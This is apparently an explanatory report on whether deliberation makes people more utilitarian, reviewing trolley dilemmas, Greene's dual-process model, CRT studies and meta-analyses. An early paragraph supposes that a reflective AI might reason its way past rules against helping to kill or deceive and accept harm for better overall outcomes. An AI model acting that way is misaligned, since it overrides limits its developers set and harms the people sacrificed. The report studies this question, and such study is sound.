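# Does reflection make people more consequentialist? The human evidence and what it says about reflective AI

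## What counts as a consequentialist judgment, and what counts as reflection?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. Since about 2001, psychologists have studied whether people move towards consequentialist answers when they think harder about a moral problem. The psychologist Joshua Greene expects that they do, because on his dual-process model quick emotional responses favour rules such as "do not kill" and effortful thinking favours counting lives. The evidence comes from experiments that hurry people or slow them down, comparisons between more and less reflective people, surveys of professional philosophers and, most recently, language models that write out reasoning before they answer.

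The question also matters in practice for AI. Developers train language models to respect rules, such as rules against helping to kill or deceive people. If reflection itself leads to consequentialism, a system that reflects well might reason its way out of those rules and accept harm to a few people whenever the overall outcome looked better. Writers on AI often associate consequentialism with maximizing a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. But a utility function can also implement something close to a morality of rules, according to the entry on consequentialism at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

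### Three moral theories

Consequentialism alone doesn't specify which results are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example that even a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas would qualify. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures results by everyone's well-being, counted equally. By the encyclopedia's count, the classic version defended by Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick combines eleven separate claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. The two that matter most for the experiments are that an act is right only if its results are the best available, not merely good enough, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else, so a stranger's life counts as much as one's own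 child's.

Deontology is the view that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others even when breaking them would have better results. In the familiar forms described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), keeping the rules is not a good to be maximized, so a person may not kill an innocent even to stop other people from committing five such killings. Deontologists usually add permissions, such as allowing a parent to save her own child instead of two others. They disagree about whether a rule still holds when keeping it would lead to catastrophe. Absolutists hold that it does, while threshold deontologists hold that it no longer applies once enough is at stake. On a threshold view, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to save a thousand. A persistent difficulty for that view is explaining why the threshold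 is where it is.

### Switch and Footbridge

Most of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which harming one person would save several others. The best known descend from Foot's (1967) essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices exchange one life for five, and Foot asked why people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man but recoil from what the judge would have to do.

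Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a passer-by, and psychologists now call her version Switch. You are walking beside a trolley track. A trolley is heading toward five people, its brakes have failed, and its driver has fainted. You can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If you do nothing, it will kill the five.

In Footbridge, you are standing on a bridge over the track. An out-of-control trolley is heading for five workmen beyond the bridge, and only a very heavy weight dropped in its path can stop it. A very large man is leaning over the railing next to you. If you push him onto the track, the trolley will kill him but stop before it reaches the five. Thomson thought that the bystander in Switch may throw the switch, but everyone she asked about Footbridge told her that the push would be wrong. *Untested Assumptions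 and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a review of the dual-process research, reports that people in later experiments also endorse acting in Switch more often than in Footbridge.

A utilitarian who takes the stories as told approves of acting in both. Foot and Thomson reached their verdicts on the trolley by different reasoning. For Foot, the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he faces two duties not to injure and should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure someone in order to aid others, and the duty to aid is weaker than the duty not to injure. Thomson saw that this does not explain why a bystander may turn the trolley, since he kills nobody if he does nothing. She proposed that one may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that the means do not infringe any serious right of the fewer. Turning a trolley onto another track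 infringes nobody's rights, but shoving a man off a bridge infringes his, even if he lands unhurt. "Rights trump utilities," she wrote, though she admitted that it was not clear to her why redirected threats should be exempt at all.

### What approving the push shows

Psychologists call approval of the harmful act that saves more people a utilitarian answer, whatever the person's reason for giving it. The label fits the answer, since utilitarianism implies the push. But giving that answer doesn't make someone a utilitarian, because people with quite different moral views can approve the push too.

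In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues from everyday morality that someone can approve of pushing one person to save five without being a utilitarian. Most people think it better to save more lives than fewer. Most also think that a rule can give way in an emergency, and very few accept Kant's claim that one may not lie even to prevent a murder. Someone with these two beliefs can decide that five lives outweigh the rule against pushing and keep every other rule. A utilitarian rejects all such rules as independent limits on doing good, so giving up one of them is at most a very small step towards utilitarianism. Kahane points out that socialists reject certain rules about property, and nobody takes this as a sign of utilitarianism. A threshold deontologist, who thinks killing is permissible when enough lives are at stake, would also approve of the push if five lives were enough,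 although philosophers who hold this view usually set the threshold much higher.

The wording of the question also matters. Experimenters often ask only whether the push is acceptable or appropriate, but a utilitarian believes it is required. A participant who says yes may think that letting the five die would be acceptable too, which a utilitarian must deny. A yes also does not show that the participant is impartial. The participant might well answer differently if the man on the bridge were their brother, though the utilitarian verdict would be the same.

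In a case from Thomson's essay known as Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type declines to give up his. If only the number of lives mattered, the surgeon should kill him and take his organs. Kahane observes that almost no one finds this acceptable. So most of the people who would throw the switch can't be deciding by counting lives alone.

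Refusing the push is an equally weak sign of deontology. Some consequentialists judge rules by their results and acts by the rules, so they can refuse too. Critics object that keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good is irrational rule-worship, but even if the critics are right, the people who hold this theory are still consequentialists.

Quinlan and Cohen argue that researchers can't infer how people reason from a yes or no answer without assuming that people use only consequentialist or non-consequentialist reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes in applying it. An even split between yes and no could come from two groups who reason differently, or from people answering at random.

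Some purposes don't require a standard this strict. A noisy measure can still detect that extra thinking time changes answers if the noise is the same with and without the extra time, but it may not be. Suppose that 20% of people approve the push when they have time to think, and that a deadline makes a third of them answer at random. Approval under the deadline then rises to 30%, and thinking seems to have made people more deontological. In a version of Switch that 80% approve, the same random answering lowers approval to 70%, and thinking seems to have made people more utilitarian, though nobody's moral reasoning has changed in either case.

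### Four things called reflection

"Reflection" is at least as slippery a word, and researchers have used it for four different things.

One kind of reflection is deliberation, which is effortful conscious thinking about a single judgment over seconds or minutes. Experimenters reduce it by setting a deadline or by having people remember a pattern of dots while they answer. They increase it by imposing a delay or asking people to think carefully. If people are randomly assigned to these treatments, a reliable difference in their answers must come from the treatment, but not necessarily from deliberation, since a tight deadline can also keep people from understanding the story.

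Reflection can also mean a lasting habit of checking first impressions. Researchers mostly measure this habit with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short puzzles that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that 68.1% of participants in its sample answered 10 cents and 28.3% answered correctly.

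Critics have suspected that the CRT is really a mathematics test. Two of them, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, worked with Frederick and others to test this in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). They gave 4,407 people eight puzzles of the CRT type and eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. The two scores correlated strongly, at 0.75, but the puzzles predicted numerical skill less well than the mathematics problems did. They were better at predicting everything else the researchers measured, including performance on trick questions that need little or no arithmetic. The researchers then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average rose from 2.7 to 3.9 correct out of eight, and the revised scores were more like those of an ordinary mathematics test, as one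 would expect if people no longer had to notice their own errors.

The CRT does seem to measure the habit of reflection, but it also measures a good deal of mathematical ability. Anyone who finds that high scorers give more utilitarian answers still has to show which of the two is responsible. Familiarity also weakens the test, because a person who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before can answer 5 cents without checking anything.

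People also use "reflection" to mean thinking about reasons and arguments. This sense is defined by what a person thinks about, so neither a long deliberation nor a high CRT score guarantees it. A person can spend a whole minute on Footbridge rehearsing a first reaction, and someone with a perfect CRT score may never have wondered why shoving a man should differ from turning a trolley. Thomson's article is a long example of this kind of reflection. She rejects the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die because it would forbid the bystander to touch the switch, then looks for a replacement that fits both cases. This led her to a more exact account of rights. One philosopher is not evidence of a general tendency, but her case shows that thinking about reasons can lead to something other than counting lives.

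The last kind of reflection is years of study, which adds a literature, teachers, and objections from colleagues. Researchers study its effects by surveying philosophers or by comparing students before and after a course. People aren't randomly assigned to careers in philosophy, so a difference between philosophers and everyone else may be due to who enters the field and who stays.

Evidence about one of these activities may not apply to another. Even if ten extra seconds made people more willing to push, ten years might have the opposite effect, because a person who keeps thinking may find objections to the answer that seemed right after ten seconds. A correlation between CRT scores and utilitarian answers would not show that more reflection would change a given person's mind, since schooling could explain both. And the dual-process model could still be true if most philosophers turned out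 to be deontologists, because it describes what happens during a single judgment.

### The statistics

When people rate an act on a scale, researchers usually report a standardized mean difference. This is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. Suppose people with extra time rate the push at 3.8 out of 7 on average, hurried people rate it at 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The standardized difference is then 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. It is written *d*, or *g* when corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings are bell-shaped, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

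The common measure for yes-or-no answers is the odds ratio, which is one group's odds of approval divided by the other's. The odds are the share who approve divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. If 50% approve at the start, the odds are 0.50 / 0.50 = 1, and an odds ratio of 1.18 raises them to 1.18. The new share is 1.18 / (1 + 1.18) = 0.541, so approval rises from 50% to about 54%. From a starting point of 20%, the same ratio gives about 23%. By a standard conversion, an odds ratio of 1.18 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.09, less than half the conventional value for a small effect. When the comparison uses a score such as the CRT, the odds ratio usually describes the change in odds for each additional point or standard deviation.

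A confidence interval expresses how uncertain an estimate is. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If 54 of 100 people approve in one group and 50 of 100 in the other, the odds ratio is 1.17, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 2.05. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so the data are compatible with no effect, a fair-sized effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. With 5,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to between 1.09 and 1.27. A result is usually called statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes the value that means no difference.

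Publication bias arises when statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Its effect is worst for small studies. Suppose a study has 100 people in each of two groups, and 50% of one group approves. Approval in the other group has to reach about 64% for the difference to be significant. If the true figure is 54%, the real difference is only 4 points, so any study of that size that finds a significant effect in the right direction overstates it more than threefold. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, will then overstate the effect too. Analysts check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and they can estimate what the average would have been if the missing studies had been published. These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, and different methods can give different estimates of the remaining effect.

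## Why did psychologists link deliberation to utilitarian judgments?

Foot and Thomson looked for a principle that would justify turning the trolley and forbid the push. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, looked instead for a psychological explanation of how nearly everyone comes to separate the two cases when hardly anyone can give a satisfying reason. Most people still approve of turning the trolley when the side track loops back, so that the trolley would reach the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Turning it then uses the man as a means, so using someone as a means doesn't seem to explain why people reject the push. Greene and his co-authors proposed that the difference between Switch and Footbridge lies in how strongly each story engages people's emotions.

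### The two processes

The dual-process model grew out of this proposal. It holds that a person who reads Footbridge imagines shoving a man to his death, which automatically sets off a strong negative feeling. A slower, effortful process works out that one death is better than five, either by comparing costs and benefits or by applying a conscious rule such as "do what is best for the most people". The two processes favour opposite answers in Footbridge, and most people follow the feeling and refuse to push. Anyone who approves has to resist the feeling, which takes cognitive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response in favour of a deliberate one. The thought of throwing a switch arouses much less feeling, so in Switch most people follow the slower process's answer and approve.

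Greene and his co-authors compared the conflict in Footbridge to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. When the word "red" appears in green ink, reading it gets in the way of saying "green".

The model does not explain why pushing upsets people more than throwing a switch. To sort a larger set of stories, the 2001 team called a dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely deflect an existing threat, a condition close to Thomson's. They called all other moral dilemmas "impersonal". Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, describes these criteria as a guess the team had to make because brain scans using only two stories would have been too noisy. What matters might instead be physical contact or the intention to harm, and the model could still be right if so.

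Several predictions follow from the model. If approving the push takes effort, a distracting second task should make utilitarian answers slower or rarer without slowing refusals. A deadline should make utilitarian answers rarer because it cuts the slow process short. People who habitually think things through should give more utilitarian answers. People with blunted emotions should approve the push more often than others but answer Switch the same way, since Switch arouses little feeling in anyone.

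None of this implies that the utilitarian answer is correct. Greene later used the model in arguments about ethics, but in the 2001 paper he and his colleagues claimed only to describe how people make moral judgments.

### Emotion and the refusal to push

The first evidence came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood flow to estimate activity in different parts of the brain. Two groups of nine students each judged 60 dilemmas in the scanner. Some were personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to throw people off a sinking lifeboat, some were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep the money from a lost wallet, and some had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to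 emotion. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, although one of these differences did not recur in the second group.

If the interpretation is sound, stories like Footbridge engage emotion more than stories like Switch. But this doesn't show that emotion makes people refuse, because the scans compared kinds of story rather than kinds of answer. As Quinlan and Cohen point out, the scans gave no evidence that approving and refusing involve different parts of the brain.

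It is also uncertain whether activity in these brain regions indicates emotion. The regions overlap with the default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander, and more recent work links activity in this network to how much detail a person has in mind. A story about pushing a man off a bridge may just be more vivid than one about a wallet. In a small check by the 2001 team, five people named the colours of emotional and neutral words, and the supposed emotion areas did not respond more to the emotional words. The team took this as evidence that reading emotional language could not by itself explain their main result, but it also gives some reason to doubt that these areas track emotion in general.

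Brain damage offers a better test of cause and effect. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. The patients had largely normal intelligence and knew the usual moral norms, but felt much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than normal. The study compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

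The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal stories much as the others did. They also rejected the proposed action in all eight personal stories on which the comparison groups were practically unanimous, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The difference appeared in the other 13 personal stories, which the researchers called high-conflict, such as one about smothering a baby to save a number of people. In all 13, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group approved of the action. The patients' odds of approving were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the people with other brain damage. If half of the healthy people approve, the first figure implies approval by about 82% of the patients. Greene (2009) describes the result as about five times more utilitarian judgments, but that ratio applies to the odds, and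 the number of approvals rises by much less.

The patients rejected the acts in the low-conflict stories, so they were not simply saying yes to everything or indifferent to harm. The result therefore supports the claim that emotion helps to produce refusals. But with six patients, the estimate is rough, and the difference from the healthy group only just reached the usual threshold for significance. And participants were asked whether they *would* do the act, which is not quite the same as whether they thought it right.

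Researchers dispute what the damage took away. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza, two neuroscientists, argued that it extended to an area that Greene's group had credited with producing utilitarian answers, so on the dual-process model the patients should have given fewer of them. Greene replied that the damage had removed the emotional response, which left nothing for that area to override. Proponents of the model later proposed that the ventromedial region combines feelings and explicit rules into an overall judgment. If so, the patients may not only have lacked feelings but also had trouble weighing them. On either reading, we can learn little about deliberation from the patients' approval, because nothing in the experiment made them think harder than anyone else.

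### Deliberation and approval of the push

The claim that approving of a personal harm takes effort was first based on response times. In the second of the 2001 experiments, people took longer to call a personal harm "appropriate" than to call it "inappropriate", and no such gap appeared for the other dilemmas. Greene and his co-authors took the delay as a sign that people who approved had to overcome their feelings.

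McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed these times story by story in 2009 and traced the gap to a few stories in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harm. Suppose people take six seconds to answer either way when a story divides them, and three seconds to reject a harm that serves no good purpose. If half of all rejections are of pointless harms, rejections average 4.5 seconds and approvals six, even though approving takes no longer than rejecting in the stories that divide people. When McGuire and colleagues removed the stories with near-unanimous rejections, the gap disappeared. Greene accepted in his 2009 reply that the original times did not support his theory.

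Another problem was that many of the dilemmas didn't offer a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. Other researchers showed them to five professional philosophers and found that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones did.

It isn't clear that the model predicted the gap between quick refusals and slow approvals. Quinlan and Cohen observe that if the first process to finish determines the answer, the fast emotional process will nearly always do so before the slow one can interfere. If people instead wait for both processes to finish, refusals should be as slow as approvals. Predicting the gap requires specifying how the processes compete, which Greene's group had not done.

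In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) avoided the main fault of the first imaging study by comparing different answers to the same kind of story, difficult personal dilemmas. When people gave utilitarian answers, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to abstract reasoning and cognitive control. Difficult dilemmas also produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict between responses. Both results are what one would expect if people reason their way past a feeling. But the dorsolateral area takes part in many kinds of decision, so its activity is weak evidence for any particular kind of reasoning. Utilitarian answers also went with activity in an area associated with emotion, which Greene and colleagues conceded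 counted against the simple view that utilitarian judgment is all "cognition" and refusal all emotion.

Imaging can't show that deliberation causes the answer. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested whether it does in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. Participants read high-conflict dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time. In the load condition, a stream of digits ran underneath the text, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers but had no reliable effect on the speed of deontological ones. If it slowed them by occupying controlled thinking, then utilitarian answers depend on such thinking more than deontological ones do.

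However, people under load gave just as many utilitarian answers as people without it. This matters more than the delay for whether deliberation makes people more utilitarian. The researchers suggested that participants had been determined to push through the distraction. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, that explanation makes sense only if participants already knew that they wanted to reach the utilitarian answer. The article also suggests that the delay may have occurred because participants went back to check how many lives were at stake, since utilitarian answers often depend on numbers and the distracting task consisted of numbers. A distracting task with letters or faces would help distinguish the two explanations.

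In the 2008 data, when participants didn't have the extra task, those who gave few utilitarian answers were slower when they gave one, as the model predicts, but those who gave many were faster. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up these people's utilitarian judgments, and left identifying it to later research. A simpler possibility is that some people find saving the larger number the obvious answer and don't need to overcome anything to give it.

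A deadline is a more direct test, because the model predicts that it will change the answers themselves. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that people who had to answer quickly gave fewer utilitarian answers to high-conflict dilemmas. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, list this among the experiments that found the predicted pattern, though they list nearly as many that did not. Random guessing moves answers toward an even split, so it could produce such a fall only in dilemmas where more than half of people would otherwise approve of the utilitarian action. A preference for doing nothing is harder to rule out, because the utilitarian answer in these dilemmas is to act. A hurried person who falls back on inaction therefore gives the same answer as one who feels that killing is wrong.

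Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to encourage deliberation rather than restrict it. They had some participants solve the puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas. They reasoned that someone who has just noticed that an intuitive answer like "ten cents" is wrong will also be slower to trust a first reaction to a moral story. Solving the puzzles first increased utilitarian answers, and people who did better on the puzzles gave more such answers. If this interpretation is right, briefly encouraging reflection can change people's moral judgments, not just how long they take to make them.

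The main difficulty is that the puzzles also involve arithmetic. Solving them may prompt people to calculate, and so to count lives in the dilemmas. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment by Kvaran, Nichols and Sanfey (2013) in which mathematical puzzles before the dilemmas also had the predicted effect, so the effect may not depend on people catching themselves in an error. The link between puzzle scores and dilemma answers is also only a correlation.

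The second experiment in the same paper was about consensual incest between adult siblings, not about how many lives to save. Most people condemn such incest at once and continue to condemn it after hearing arguments against their view. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, and the strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when they had extra time to think. So deliberation can make people more responsive to the quality of an argument. This is good evidence that moral judgment is not all gut feeling, but it does not show that deliberation favours utilitarianism, because the experiment offered a strong argument on only one side. Extra time might have helped a strong argument for keeping a rule just as much.

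### Two tendencies instead of one scale

In Patil and colleagues' version of the model, concern for the outcome and aversion to causing harm are independent, so a person can be strong in both or weak in both. Sacrificial dilemmas are written so that the two conflict, and a yes-or-no question about the push makes people seem to lie somewhere on a line between deontology and utilitarianism.

Suppose each tendency has a strength from 0 to 10, and people approve the push when their concern for the outcome is greater than their aversion to the harm. Someone with a 9 for outcomes and an 8 for aversion approves, and so does someone with a 3 and a 2, even though the first person is torn and the second does not much care either way.

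The same ambiguity affects experiments on deliberation. A person with a 6 for outcomes and an 8 for aversion refuses to push. The person will approve if thinking longer raises the 6 to a 9, but also if it dulls the aversion and lowers the 8 to a 5. Patil and colleagues consider the second explanation possible, since good reasoners might be better at suppressing an emotional response. Only in the first case has deliberation made the person care more about the results. To tell the cases apart, researchers need stories in which causing harm does not save the most lives, so that concern for outcomes and aversion to harm sometimes favor the same choice.

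## Does making people think harder change their answers?

In 2008, Greene's group tested the effect of a distracting task on 82 participants. Researchers have now run more than a hundred experiments that make people think either more or less before they judge a moral dilemma, and two meta-analyses have pooled the results. Both put the average effect of extra deliberation close to zero, but their conclusions differ on whether there is any effect.

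### Four ways to change how hard people think

In cognitive load studies, participants judge a dilemma while doing a second task that needs attention, such as remembering a pattern of five scattered dots. The comparison group remembers an easy pattern, such as four dots in a row, or has no second task. The hard task is supposed to leave less working memory for the dilemma, but it may also make people read the dilemma carelessly or stop trying. Others concentrate on the dilemma and forget the dots, so the load has not reduced their deliberation.

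Ego depletion experiments tire people out, usually before they see the dilemmas. They are based on the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, and that using it up leaves people less able or less willing to think hard. Psychologists dispute whether such a supply exists, and the treatments have little in common. Some researchers have people do a tedious attention task or pedal hard on an exercise bike, and one team kept 26 people awake for 53 hours. Stress is another common treatment, and it affects feelings as well as reasoning. Youssef and colleagues (2012) put 65 people through a standard stress test and found fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, with no change in impersonal ones. Under the dual-process model, either weaker reasoning or a stronger emotional reaction to the thought of pushing someone could alone produce this result.

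Researchers can also prompt people to think. They tell some participants to consider the story carefully and others to go with their first reaction, or they hand out the CRT puzzles beforehand. But participants given direct instructions may guess which answer the experimenter wants. Someone told to be logical about a story full of numbers might reasonably conclude that this means comparing the numbers. The results also depend on what people are told to think about. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that asking people for the reasons behind their choices made them more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

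Time restrictions either set a deadline, which may hurt comprehension, as already mentioned, or make participants wait before answering. Experimenters can't make participants spend the wait thinking about the dilemma.

Many experimenters check whether their treatment worked, most often by comparing response times. This check is weak because a longer response time doesn't show that people spent the extra time thinking about the moral problem.

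### Two meta-analyses

The smaller meta-analysis covers 68 studies (14,003 participants), each using at least one of these four methods. Its average effect is *g* = 0.06 toward more utilitarian answers with more deliberation, as the dual-process model predicts. The *p*-value is 0.057, which means that if deliberation had no effect, an average at least this far from zero would occur 5.7% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit for significance. *Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), the larger meta-analysis, covers 139 studies and reports an odds ratio of 1.18, which is clearly significant. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55 converts it to a standardized difference that can be compared with *g*.

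| | Smaller meta-analysis | Fahrenwaldt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 68 | 139 |
| Separate effects | 109 | 731 |
| Estimate as published | *g* = 0.06 | odds ratio 1.18 |
| Standardized difference (95% interval) | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Approval with more deliberation, if 50% approve with less | about 53% | about 54% |

On a common scale, the two results are hard to distinguish because their intervals mostly overlap. Even an effect at the top of either interval would raise approval only from 50% to about 56%. Only one result is statistically significant, mainly because the larger meta-analysis has more data and so a narrower interval. The two meta-analyses also draw on much of the same literature, so they don't independently confirm each other.

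The two meta-analyses differ in which studies they include. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues searched the grey literature (theses and other work outside the journals) as well as published articles. The smaller meta-analysis includes a few theses, which supply 12 of its 109 effects, but it is limited to studies of adults reported in English. It also includes only studies asking for a moral judgment, such as whether an act is acceptable or whether one should do it, so it excludes studies that ask "Would you push?"

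This last rule can change the answer. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, ran one experiment that asked people whether they would make the sacrifice and two that asked whether it was morally acceptable. Having to remember a difficult dot pattern made people less willing to make the sacrifice themselves. It did not make them less likely to call it acceptable, and in one of the two acceptability experiments they did so more often, though the difference was not significant. What people would do depends on courage as well as morality, so there is a good case for analysing the two questions separately. But anyone who wants to predict behaviour may care more about what people say they would do, which the smaller meta-analysis leaves out.

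If the true effect is about 0.09, most of the individual experiments had little chance of detecting it. The average study in the smaller meta-analysis had just under 200 participants. With 100 people in each of two groups, an effect of 0.09 comes out statistically significant about one time in ten. A study would need nearly 2,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The replications of two founding experiments that Cova and colleagues published in 2018, as part of a project on the reliability of experimental philosophy, have the same problem. They used 85 people for the digit-monitoring task, about as many as Greene's group had, and 298 for the experiment in which some people solve CRT puzzles first. With 298 people split evenly, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 is still only about 12%. A single experiment of this size can't settle whether deliberation has a small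 effect, whatever its result.

### Publication bias and differences between studies

The smaller meta-analysis shows signs of publication bias. Results from small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, but almost none of the published ones are strongly against the dual-process model. The 12 effects from theses also average −0.05, compared with 0.08 for the peer-reviewed ones, although with so few effects from theses the gap could easily be chance.

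One standard correction, trim-and-fill, adds hypothetical missing studies until the scatter is symmetrical. It added 17, which lowered the average to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. Another correction, PET-PEESE, estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, based on how strongly the reported effect depends on a study's imprecision. It gave −0.11, which would correspond to a fall in approval from 50% to about 45%. That effect is significant, but in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. PET-PEESE tends to over-correct, so this result is better evidence that the effect is near zero than that deliberation makes people more deontological.

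Both corrections assume that small studies report larger effects because those with weak results went unpublished. But small studies are also often run in a laboratory, where an experimenter can make sure that participants do the distracting task, while large ones tend to recruit people online. If laboratory treatments work better, small studies would find larger effects even without publication bias. Consistent with this, the effect among students was 0.15 and differed significantly from zero, and it was smaller among online workers and other groups. Samples from Europe also averaged 0.15. But nobody had predicted either difference, and dividing the same studies in seven ways will usually produce a few significant subgroups.

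A defender of the dual-process model could reply that the average effect is small because the treatments are weak. If a deadline changes how much thinking only one participant in five does, a rise of 4 percentage points in the whole group would be a rise of 20 points among the people it affected. The smaller meta-analysis provides some support for this reply. Nearly half of its effects come from studies that did not check whether the treatment worked. Where a check showed that it did, the average effect was 0.11 and statistically significant.

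Other comparisons fit this defence badly. Studies with successful checks did not differ significantly from the rest. Studies that combined several methods, such as a deadline and an instruction to answer fast, should have changed deliberation more than those using either alone. Their average effect was −0.09, just significant in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. The model also predicts the clearest effects in personal dilemmas such as Footbridge, and Greene's group had recommended testing it only on those. Studies that used only personal dilemmas averaged 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.13. The average was 0.05, still not significant, for personal dilemmas that divide people, which Greene and his colleagues considered the proper test.

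The results also vary far more than chance would explain. Cochran's *Q*, which measures this variation, should be about 108 if 109 effects differ only by chance, but it was 433. So the average effect of 0.06 doesn't apply uniformly across experiments. Deliberation may make people more utilitarian in some circumstances and less so in others, and nobody can yet say reliably which circumstances have which effect.

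### A more favourable review

A 2021 systematic review of 53 articles on sacrificial dilemmas is more favorable to Greene's view. It covers factors that change people's answers without changing which answer is utilitarian, including mood, stress, wording, and whether people read the story in a foreign language. It reports average effects for 36 such factors and concludes that controlled thinking does drive utilitarian judgments, and that the influence of emotion on deontological judgments depends on whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

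This review deserves weight because it draws on a much wider range of evidence than studies of load and deadlines. But it averages only factors that significantly influence judgment, so it shows how far answers move when something moves them, not how often attempts to change deliberation fail, which is the main finding of the two meta-analyses. Several of its factors may also work through feeling. For example, people give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language, and experiments on why have pointed to weaker emotions and a greater sense of distance from the story, rather than to the extra effort making people think harder. Like the results from patients with prefrontal damage, this supports the claim that emotion holds people back from endorsing the push, but it isn't evidence that thinking leads them to endorse it.

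Some factors don't fit either half of the model. People who judge Footbridge first are less likely to approve of turning the trolley in Switch than people who judge Switch first. The order doesn't obviously change how much people deliberate, and studies have found no difference in emotional involvement that would explain the effect.

### A large experiment with a deadline

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) ran the most informative single experiment for this report, published in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. They gave 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States four dilemmas and asked each time whether the harmful act was morally right. Two were Switch and Footbridge. In Fumes, a hospital watchman can divert poisonous gas from a room with three patients to a room with one. In Lifeboat, everyone aboard an overloaded boat will drown unless someone throws overboard an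 injured man, who will die in any case. Half of the participants had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

Across the four stories, hurried people gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and delayed people 45.3%. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the one the dual-process model predicts. The effect is about 0.10 in that opposite direction, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.22 to 0.02. This interval excludes the pooled estimate of 0.09 in the predicted direction, even though the experiment was only large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17. The gap between men (53.0%) and women (44.2%) was more than twice as large as the gap between hurried and delayed people.

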